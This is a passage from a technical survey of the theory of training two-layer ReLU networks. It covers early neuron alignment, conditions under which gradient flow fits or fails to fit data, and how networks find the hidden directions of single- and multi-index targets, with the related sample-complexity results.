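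Neurons with positive output weights turn in the direction that increases (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼσ(w·xⱼ), the correlation between the neuron's output and the labels, while those with negative output weights turn in the direction that decreases it. They settle where w is parallel to D, and each on/off pattern contains at most one such direction. Maennel and colleagues described this behaviour in 2018 with heuristic arguments. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves it for general data, provided that |a| ≥ ‖w‖ at the start and the correlation function has no saddle points. By a time proportional to ln(1/λ), every neuron has either aligned with one of these directions or switched off for all examples, except a small share that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way. The required λ depends on the data but not on the width m.

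### Inputs at right angles

Early alignment does no harm when the inputs are orthogonal, because each example then affects a neuron's response only to itself. While a neuron is on for example k,

d(w·xₖ)/dt = (a/n)(yₖ − f(xₖ))‖xₖ‖².

A neuron with a positive output weight therefore responds more and more strongly to an example with a positive label until the network fits that label. It gradually switches off for examples with negative labels.

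*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) follows the whole training run in this case, starting from small weights with |a| = ‖w‖. After the alignment phase, the neurons that are active on all the positive examples grow fastest, because they have the largest D. They fit all the positive labels while the other neurons are still tiny. The network then stays near a saddle point until a second group of neurons, with negative output weights, fits the negative labels. A PL inequality holds near the solution, so the loss then converges to zero exponentially. As λ tends to zero, the final network has the smallest weights of all networks that fit the data.

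The theorem assumes that at least one neuron of each sign is initially active on every example whose label has that sign. With n = 20 and ten labels of each sign, a random neuron is positive and active on all ten positive examples with probability 1/2,048, so the network needs several thousand neurons. With n = 1,000 it needs more than 10¹⁵⁰. The condition is this strict because the theorem also describes which solution training finds. Fitting the data alone takes far fewer neurons.

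### Nearly orthogonal inputs and log n neurons

Dana and colleagues drop the exponential width and allow the inputs to interact slightly. Let s be the smallest squared length of an input, and let ω be the operator norm of the matrix of inner products between different inputs, meaning the most by which it can stretch a vector. They assume that

ω < (s/√n) · (smallest |yⱼ| / largest |yⱼ|).

Random inputs satisfy this if the dimension is high enough. For inputs of length 1, the inner products are of order 1/√d and ω is of order √(n/d). This is below 1/√n when d exceeds a constant times n². The main result for random data then requires

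- d ≥ C(n² + n log(1/ε)) for a constant C, with inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance,
- m ≥ 8 log(n/ε) neurons,
- starting weights with |a| ≥ ‖w‖ for every neuron, at any overall scale.

With probability at least 1 − ε, gradient flow converges to zero loss exponentially, at a rate of at least order 1/n. The labels can be unrelated to the inputs, but they must be bounded and not too close to zero.

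The proof has three steps, written here for output scale 1/m with time measured in units of m.

1. **The loss keeps falling as long as some neuron is on for every example.** The squared gradient, in these units of time, is at least (2/n)(s − ω)·A times the loss. For each example, take the sum of a² over the neurons that are on for it, divided by m. A is the smallest of these values. This is a PL inequality along the path of training, and the factor 1/n appears because each example contributes only 1/n of the gradient.
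2. **An example that has a suitable neuron never loses all of them.** Suppose yᵢ > 0, and consider the neuron with a > 0 that responds most strongly to xᵢ. If the network's output on xᵢ is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must be on there. If the output is zero or negative, the error is at least yᵢ, so example i pulls the neuron towards itself with a strength of at least (a/n)·s·yᵢ. The other examples can oppose this by at most (a/n)·ω·‖y − f‖. Since the loss never rises, ‖y − f‖ stays of order √n, and the condition on ω ensures that the pull from example i wins.
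3. **At the start, every example probably has a suitable neuron.** A random neuron is on for a given example with probability ½, and its output weight has the same sign as the label with probability ½.

The third step is where the logarithm comes from. A neuron suits a given example with probability ¼, so all m neurons miss it with probability (¾)ᵐ. For n examples, the expected number missed is n(¾)ᵐ, which is also an upper bound on the probability that any example is missed. For n = 1,000:

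| Neurons m | Expected number of examples without a suitable neuron |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56 |
| 20 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 41 | 0.0075 |

With 1,000 examples, 41 neurons make the probability of a miss less than 1%, and a million examples would require 24 more. The formula 8 log(n/ε) gives 93 neurons for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and the extra neurons allow for an unlucky draw of the data. For exactly orthogonal inputs, on the order of log n neurons are also necessary, because a neuron that is off for an example can never switch on for it.

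The condition |a| ≥ ‖w‖ ensures that a suitable neuron's output weight keeps the right sign. Dana and colleagues show that training can fail without it, using two neurons and two orthogonal inputs, one with a large positive label and one with a smaller negative label. Both neurons start active on both inputs, with output weights close to zero. The positive label dominates and makes both output weights positive. The negative label then makes both neurons inactive on its input, so neither can fit that label. PyTorch's default initialisation does not satisfy the condition, because a vector of many input weights usually has a larger norm than a single output weight.

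The rate of order 1/n is a lower bound, and training can speed up over time. Suppose one neuron fits n orthogonal inputs of length 1, all with label 1. Its response to each is ‖w‖/√n, and a times this response must equal 1. If |a| = ‖w‖, then a² = √n, and the PL constant grows from order 1/n to order a²/n = 1/√n. Dana and colleagues prove that the rate lies between these two orders for orthogonal data. They conjecture that it usually ends at the faster one, and their experiments with d = 2,000 support this.

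Dana and colleagues prove their results for gradient flow. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient descent with small finite steps, for networks with one or two neurons and fixed output weights. Its results still need d of order n². Under suitable starting conditions, the final weights are close but not equal to the smallest weights that achieve the global minimum. For inputs without a preferred direction, the distance between the two is of order √(n/d).

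### Three examples that no width can fit

The opposite happens when all the inputs point in similar directions. Boursier and Flammarion's *Early Alignment* paper proves this for a family of three-point datasets. One example has scalar inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Adding a coordinate fixed at 1 for the bias turns the inputs into (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), which all have positive inner products with one another. Two ReLU neurons can fit the data exactly, one rising to the left and the other to the right.

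Training from small initial weights does not find them. For example, a neuron with a positive output weight that is initially active only for the left input turns towards that input. The left input has a positive inner product with the other two, so the neuron becomes active for them as well. All three examples then pull it towards the direction (0, 1). Every neuron with a positive output weight that starts active for at least one example ends up pointing in that direction.

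The aligned neurons grow together. They are active on all three examples, so the network can only compute a linear function on the training set. It converges to the least-squares line, which is flat at height 0.7. The outputs are 0.3 too low at the two ends and 0.6 too high in the middle, and the loss is 0.09.

To first order, neurons with negative output weights cannot reduce the loss, even though they can lower the output at the middle input. The middle input is the average of the other two and the ReLU is convex, so a neuron's response there is at most the average of its responses at the two ends. Lowering the middle output with these neurons therefore lowers the two end outputs by at least twice as much in total. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active at only one end would reduce the loss, but none are left.

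Boursier and Flammarion prove that, if λ is below a threshold that does not depend on the width m, training ends at the least-squares fit on the three points. The result therefore holds for every width, including the infinite-width limit. If every neuron starts with |a| > ‖w‖, the final point is a spurious local minimum. If some neurons start with |a| = ‖w‖, they may shrink to zero, and the final point can then be a saddle.

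### Why infinite width does not help

This seems to contradict the mean-field theorems, in which a flow that converges must converge to a global minimum, but Chizat and Bach's proof requires that neurons always remain in every direction, which can fail for ordinary ReLU neurons on finitely many examples.

In the three-point example, a neuron that is off for all inputs does not move. A neuron that is barely on for the left input moves away from the boundary at a speed that does not shrink to zero near the boundary, because D jumps from zero to yⱼxⱼ/n as soon as the neuron switches on. Neighbouring neurons on opposite sides of the boundary therefore separate immediately and leave a gap. If the velocity changed smoothly, neurons close to the boundary would move arbitrarily slowly and the gap could not open.

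A continuous distribution of inputs has this smoothing effect. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, Wojtowytsch (2020) uses it to prove a conditional convergence theorem for ordinary ReLU neurons trained on the population loss from an initialisation that covers all directions. Boursier and Flammarion's example satisfies the initialisation condition but has only three inputs, so it does not contradict the theorem.

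The failure also depends on other details of the set-up. If some neurons start with |a| < ‖w‖, their output weights can change sign during alignment, and training does fit the three points. With leaky ReLU, no neuron is ever completely off, and a few turn so slowly that they still cover the missing directions. The theorem then holds only if the threshold for λ may depend on m. Boursier and Flammarion expect that neither change would prevent the failure on more complicated data. In one of their experiments, a network that did not satisfy |a| ≥ ‖w‖ still got stuck, ending up equivalent to five neurons on a dataset that needed eight.

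### When a few directions are enough

Alignment prevents a fit only if the labels need more directions than the neurons end up with. For example, two directions are enough for a linear target θ·x, since σ(θ·x) − σ(−θ·x) = θ·x. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study this target in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, with Gaussian inputs, no label noise, and both layers trained on one example at a time. For every width m ≥ 2, if the initialisation is small enough, every neuron aligns with θ or −θ and the population loss becomes as small as desired.

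In this setting, a neuron's on/off pattern does not affect the pull on it. Gaussian inputs are symmetric, so the average of (θ·x)x over any half-space w·x > 0 is θ/2. The pull is therefore the same for all neurons of one sign, and those that start larger or better aligned keep their advantage. If two neurons of the same sign start with values of |a| ± θ·w (plus for positive neurons, minus for negative ones) in the ratio 2 to 1, their contributions to the output end up in a ratio of about 4 to 1.

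For m ≥ 4 there are infinitely many other exact fits, because two pairs of opposite neurons can compute w₁·x and w₂·x for any w₁ and w₂ that sum to θ. Neither pair needs to point along θ. Tinaz and colleagues had analysed the case m = 2, where no such choice exists.

### More data can prevent a fit

Label noise can keep a network from fitting its data, even when the network is wide enough to fit every label. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. As n grows, the vector D for each on/off pattern approaches its population value, with an error of order √(d log n / n). For symmetric inputs, only two alignment directions remain, and these can represent the linear signal but not the noise. If n is at least of order d³ log d and λ is at most of order 1/d, training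 from a small initialisation ends at essentially the least-squares solution at every width, with probability close to 1 for large m and n.

The theorem assumes that no input lies close to the hyperplane where the true linear function is zero. This excludes Gaussian inputs, but they gave similar results in the experiments, which used a network with 10,000 neurons and five-dimensional inputs. The network fitted every label with up to about 3,000 training examples. With more examples, its training loss stayed close to that of least squares. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons were poorly aligned with the least-squares direction, while with 5,000 examples, 91% were well aligned. Runs with very small steps also got stuck, so this effect differs from the instability under large steps that Qiao and colleagues proposed in 2024.

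Failing to fit the noise improves predictions on new data. Least squares has an excess test error of order d/n, which shrinks with more data, whereas the networks that fitted every noisy label had a much higher test loss.

Dana and colleagues also used random labels to find the largest number of examples, n, that training can fit. With input dimension d = 100 and about 39 neurons, nearly all runs reached zero loss up to n = 2,900, and almost none did at n = 3,100 or above.

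| | Random labels (Dana and colleagues) | Noisy linear labels (Boursier and Flammarion) |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates d | 100 | 5 |
| Neurons m | about 39 | 10,000 |
| Number of weights | about 3,900 | 60,000 |
| Largest n that training fitted | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

The two thresholds coincide by chance and probably have different causes. In the first experiment, the network has barely more weights than examples, so it is close to the limit of what it can represent. In the second, it has twenty times as many weights as examples, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure.

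At d = 100, the theorem of Dana and colleagues guarantees a fit only for n of order 10, far below the observed 3,000. In further runs, the largest n that the network could fit grew in proportion to d but more slowly than m. A proof for n proportional to d therefore seems possible, but Dana and colleagues expect it to need new techniques.

Between these cases, little is proved. For orthogonal data the number of alignment directions is of order 2ⁿ, so the network keeps many different neurons after alignment. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that only a few directions remain when n is large and a small teacher supplies the labels. In their experiments, networks trained with a more complex teacher, GELU neurons or the Adam optimiser all stopped fitting the training set once n was large. The GELU runs suggest that sharp kinks in the activation function are not the only cause of failure. Smooth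 neurons keep covering all directions in the infinite-width limit, but a finite network may have too few neurons in the useful directions.

The theorems on fitting assume |a| ≥ ‖w‖ at the start, except the linear-target theorem, which allows a slight imbalance either way. They also assume either inputs that are orthogonal or nearly so, with d of order n², or a noiseless linear target with Gaussian inputs. The theorem of Dana and colleagues holds for any starting scale and any bounded labels that are not too close to zero, while the others require small starting weights. The theorems on failure also require small starting weights and |a| ≥ ‖w‖, and cover three correlated points or a restricted linear model with many examples. All of these theorems are for ReLU neurons and follow training from random or suitably chosen starts, so they do not describe the rest of the landscape.

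## How do shallow networks find the few directions a target depends on?

Fitting a training set does not guarantee good predictions on new inputs. If the target depends on only a few directions in input space, a network can predict well by aligning its neurons' weight vectors with them. For Gaussian inputs, we can calculate how long training takes to find these directions and how many examples it needs.

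A single-index target has the form g(v·x), where v is a hidden unit vector and g, the profile, is a function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on the input only through k hidden directions, with k usually much smaller than the input dimension d. Orthonormal ReLU teachers, whose traps an earlier section described, are multi-index targets.

A lazy network cannot exploit the fact that a target depends on only a few directions. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that fixed kernels need about dᴰ examples to learn a polynomial profile of degree D in d input dimensions, even if the target depends on one direction. A network whose neurons move can need far fewer examples, depending on the profile.

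### The information exponent

We can write the profile as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. If z is a standard Gaussian number, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The information exponent q is the order of the first non-zero coefficient after the constant. To find it, we average the profile's product with each polynomial in turn:

- For z, the average of z·z is 1, so q = 1.
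- For z² − 1, the product with z averages to zero, but the product with z² − 1 averages to 2, so q = 2.
- For z³ − 3z, the product with z averages to 3 − 3 = 0, and the product with z² − 1 averages to zero by symmetry. The product with z³ − 3z averages to 6, so q = 3.

Small changes to the profile can substantially change its exponent. The function z³ has exponent 1 because z³·z averages to 3, but subtracting 3z raises the exponent to 3. The ReLU has exponent 1 and |z| has exponent 2.

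### What one neuron sees

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse a student with a single neuron that already has the right profile g. Its weight vector w has length 1, so it only has to find the direction v. The population loss depends only on the overlap r = w·v. With the report's factor of ½, it is

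L = Σⱼ cⱼ²(1 − rʲ),

where cⱼ is the profile's coefficient on the j-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to have mean square 1. For the three profiles above, the loss is 1 − r, 2(1 − r²) and 6(1 − r³).

The loss falls steadily as r rises from 0 to 1, so no bad local minimum lies in between. But its slope at small r is proportional to r^(q−1), and a random start in high dimension d has an overlap r of only about 1/√d. For q ≥ 3, the points with r = 0 are saddles without a direction of negative curvature.

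Gradient flow on the sphere obeys dr/dt = (1 − r²)(−dL/dr), which we can solve exactly for these profiles. The table gives the time starting from r = 1/√d.

| Profile | Exponent q | Time to r = 0.5, d = 10,000 | Time to r = 0.5, d = 1,000,000 | Time from r = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 5.5 | 55 | 0.17 |

For q = 3 and d = 10,000, the neuron spends 97% of its time getting from r = 0.01 to r = 0.5. In general, this search phase takes time of order log d for q = 2 and d^(q/2−1) for q ≥ 3.

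Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step, needs more examples than these times imply because each example also adds noise. If it takes n steps of size η, the total time nη must reach d^(q/2−1). The random errors in the overlap add up to about η√n, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least about d^(q−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this estimate is right. The neuron needs on the order of d examples for q = 1, d log d for q = 2 and d^(q−1) for q ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors, and fewer are not enough. Once the overlap is substantial, the neuron needs on the order of d more examples to finish aligning, for every q. In their runs with d = 3,000, learning z² took about 300,000 examples and learning z³ − 3z took about 90 million, most of them used in the search. When the neuron started at r = 0.5, it learned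 both quickly.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for two-layer networks trained by standard stochastic gradient descent, which does not keep the weights on a sphere. Training needs at least roughly d^max(q−1, 1) steps.

### Lowering the exponent

The information exponent measures how hard the target is for an algorithm that uses the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input. Transforming the labels can lower it. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of y³·z is 324, not 0, so y³ has exponent 1. If y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, then y² has exponent 2, and no transformation can lower it to 1 because any function of y is even in z. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that a transformation can reach. Damian and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is 1 or 2 for every polynomial, according to *Can Neural Networks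 Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026).

Gradient descent can transform the labels itself if it uses the same examples twice. Suppose a neuron starts at w = 0, and consider only the part of the gradient that contains the label. One step on the example (x, y) gives w = ησ′(0)·y·x. The neuron's input on the same example is now w·x = cy, with c = ησ′(0)‖x‖². The next gradient step is therefore proportional to

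y σ′(cy) x,

as if the label were yσ′(cy). If σ′ has a quadratic term, this new label contains y³. A fresh example would not have this effect, because w would not depend on its label. The step size must be of order 1/d to keep c of order 1, since ‖x‖² is about d.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that reusing batches lets gradient descent find some directions in two steps that would otherwise take many. Lee and colleagues prove that, for every polynomial profile, their version of stochastic gradient descent with reused batches reaches a small population loss with d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The network needs only a polylogarithmic number of neurons. But in their theorem, the algorithm trains the input weights before the output weights, and the network uses specially chosen polynomial activations.

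For the profile z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and d = 1,000, the known rates give these numbers of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | Examples | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d⁴ | 10¹² |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once | d³ | 10⁹ |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d² | 10⁶ |
| Reused batches | d | 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues cite Damian and colleagues for the third rate. In an experiment with 1,024 ReLU neurons and the profile z³ − 3z, Lee and colleagues reached a low test error with on the order of d examples by reusing one batch. When they trained on fresh examples, the network had not begun to find the direction after more than order d² examples.

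Changing the loss also, in effect, transforms the labels. When the network's output is close to zero, the squared loss multiplies each example's gradient by −y. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, multiplies it by a clipped version of −y. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the Huber loss to learn a sum of fourth-order Hermite profiles, which is hard to learn with the squared loss.

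Their theorem covers polynomial targets that depend on a fixed number k of directions. Learning such a target takes about d examples, about d² computing time, and a width that grows more slowly than any power of d. Early in training, each step multiplies a neuron's weights by the matrix (1/n) Σⱼ ℓⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ, where ℓⱼ is the transformed label. This matrix has k large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors lie close to the hidden directions, and many noise eigenvalues of order √(d/n). Repeated multiplication suppresses the noise, so T steps need about d^(1+1/T) examples, which is d² for one step and d^1.5 for two.

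Too many steps are harmful, however, because all neurons then turn towards the strongest direction. If the weakest direction has half the eigenvalue of the strongest, its share relative to the strongest halves at every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the input weights after on the order of √(log d) steps, then train the output weights on new data. They exclude some targets in which the network can detect certain directions only after it has found others.

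### What extra neurons contribute

Extra neurons give the search more starting points. A single neuron has a 50% chance of starting with a negative overlap. If q is odd and at least 3, such a neuron drifts towards r = 0 and stalls there. With ten neurons, the probability that all of them start with a negative overlap is about 1 in 1,000.

With more neurons, the best one also starts closer to the target direction, but this shortens the search only modestly. For q = 4, the search time is proportional to 1/r², where r is the neuron's initial overlap with that direction. The best of 1,000 neurons has about ten times the typical squared overlap, so it finds the direction in about a tenth of the time.

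Additional neurons also help when the profile g is unknown. If the student's activation differs from g, the loss contains the products of their Hermite coefficients in place of cⱼ². Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is r⁴ − r² plus a constant, so a single neuron stops at r = 1/√2 (about 0.71) and never aligns fully. If the first relevant product has the wrong sign, the neuron doesn't leave r = 0. Lee and colleagues avoid these failures by giving neurons different activations and biases, then combining them through the output weights to match the unknown profile.

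### Many directions, one after another

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a target Σⱼ aⱼ g(vⱼ·x) with k orthonormal directions vⱼ, where k can grow up to a small power of d. The strengths aⱼ are non-negative and their squares sum to 1. The profile g is even and has exponent q > 2, which makes each direction slow to find but makes the problem easier to analyse. It excludes terms of order 1, which would pull all neurons towards a common average of the directions, and terms of order 2, which cannot distinguish equally strong directions.

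The student's neurons compute ‖wᵢ‖² g(wᵢ·x/‖wᵢ‖), which ties their output weights to the length of their input weights. All weights start very small and train together on fresh examples with the squared loss. Ren and colleagues prove that this recovers all directions if

- the width m is at least of order k log k, and
- the number of steps, which equals the number of examples, is of order d^(q−1) · poly(k)/a_min², up to logarithms, where a_min is the smallest strength.

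For k = 100, k log k is about 460, ignoring constants. The log k factor makes it likely that every direction has a neuron with a good start.

For the fourth-order Hermite profile, the squared overlap p = r² between a neuron and its direction initially obeys dp/dt ≈ 8ap², where a is the direction's strength. Its solution is

p(t) = 1/(1/p₀ − 8at).

p stays close to its starting value p₀ for most of the run, then rises sharply near t = 1/(8ap₀). With d = 10,000 and p₀ = 0.0001, p is only 0.0002 after half that time and 0.001 after 90% of it. The neuron's length grows only after its direction is right, so the loss stays flat until then and drops suddenly by about a²/2.

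The student first learns the strong directions that have a well-placed neuron. Once it has learned one, that part of the error disappears and no longer attracts other neurons, which remain available for the weaker directions. The loss therefore falls in steps.

With many directions of different strengths, the steps merge into a smooth curve. Suppose aⱼ is proportional to j^(−β), with β > ½. The student learns direction j after a time proportional to j^β, and the directions it has not yet learned leave a loss of about j^(1−2β). So, up to logarithms, the loss falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β) until it reaches a floor of order m^(1−2β) set by the width. For β = 1, training ten times as long reduces the loss tenfold until it nears this floor. In simulations with d = 2,048, k = 1,024 and β = 0.8, the best loss for a given amount of computation fell slightly faster than this theory predicts.

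### Learning from a standard start

The analysis by Ren and colleagues relies on tiny starting weights, which let the neurons move almost independently. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, start neurons at length about 1 with output scale 1/m, so the neurons interact from the beginning. Their targets have k equally strong orthonormal directions and an even profile such as |z|. The loss again falls in steps, now in the order of the Hermite expansion:

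| What the network learns | When, up to logarithms | Loss afterwards for \|z\| with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The target's average | 1/k | 3.6 |
| The space spanned by the hidden directions | 1 | 0.45 |
| The individual directions | k | close to 0 |

For comparison, a network that outputs zero has a loss of 131 on this target.

During the later steps, fitting the average keeps the neurons' average squared length at about k, so some neurons or directions can grow only if others shrink. Length first shifts from irrelevant directions into the hidden subspace, and then from neurons spread across that subspace to the few that point along a hidden direction. Weight decay speeds up both shifts.

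The theorem requires a width of at least d³, slightly more than d³ examples, and a number of directions k between roughly log² d and log³ d. The training time is of order k/log m. For d = 100, the required width is at least a million neurons, but an experiment with 250 neurons, 20 directions and 50,000 examples showed the same steps. The proof also modifies gradient flow for a short period, whereas the experiment used ordinary gradient descent. Glasgow and colleagues' finite-width theorem for one hidden direction requires a much larger power of d.

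### How much depends on Gaussian inputs?

Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, and real targets may depend on many directions that are not orthogonal. The formula for the loss in terms of the overlap relies on the Gaussian being the same in every direction and having Gaussian projections.

*On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) relaxes these properties for a single neuron with a known profile. If the inputs are still symmetric in all directions, the loss depends only on the overlap, and the sample counts of Ben Arous and colleagues hold up to constants. But the loss can now have bad minima at small overlaps. For a fourth-order profile with inputs on a sphere and d = 50, the loss is guaranteed to fall steadily only once the overlap exceeds about 0.31, while a typical initial overlap is 0.14. The neuron therefore needs a larger initial overlap than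 is typical, but the probability of getting one does not shrink as d grows.

Without this symmetry the results are weaker. If every two-dimensional projection of the inputs is within a distance of order 1/√d of a Gaussian, training can still find the direction for profiles with q ≤ 2. However, the proven probability of a good start falls like a power of 1/d, so training may need many restarts. For inputs with independent non-Gaussian coordinates, Bruna and colleagues give only a partial argument, which relies on the conjecture that training avoids weight vectors concentrated on a few coordinates. For increasing profiles such as the ReLU, earlier proofs they cite need only mild conditions on the inputs.

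Apart from these extensions, all the results assume Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on few directions. The theorems of Ren and Zhou and their colleagues also require those directions to be orthonormal. The one-neuron theorems describe the whole landscape of the overlap, but they require the profile to be known and training to start on the right side. The theorems for wider networks describe only the paths that training takes from random starts, and they depend on particular training procedures. Lee and Zhang and their colleagues train the two layers separately, Ren and colleagues use very small starting weights, and Zhou and colleagues use a modified gradient flow.
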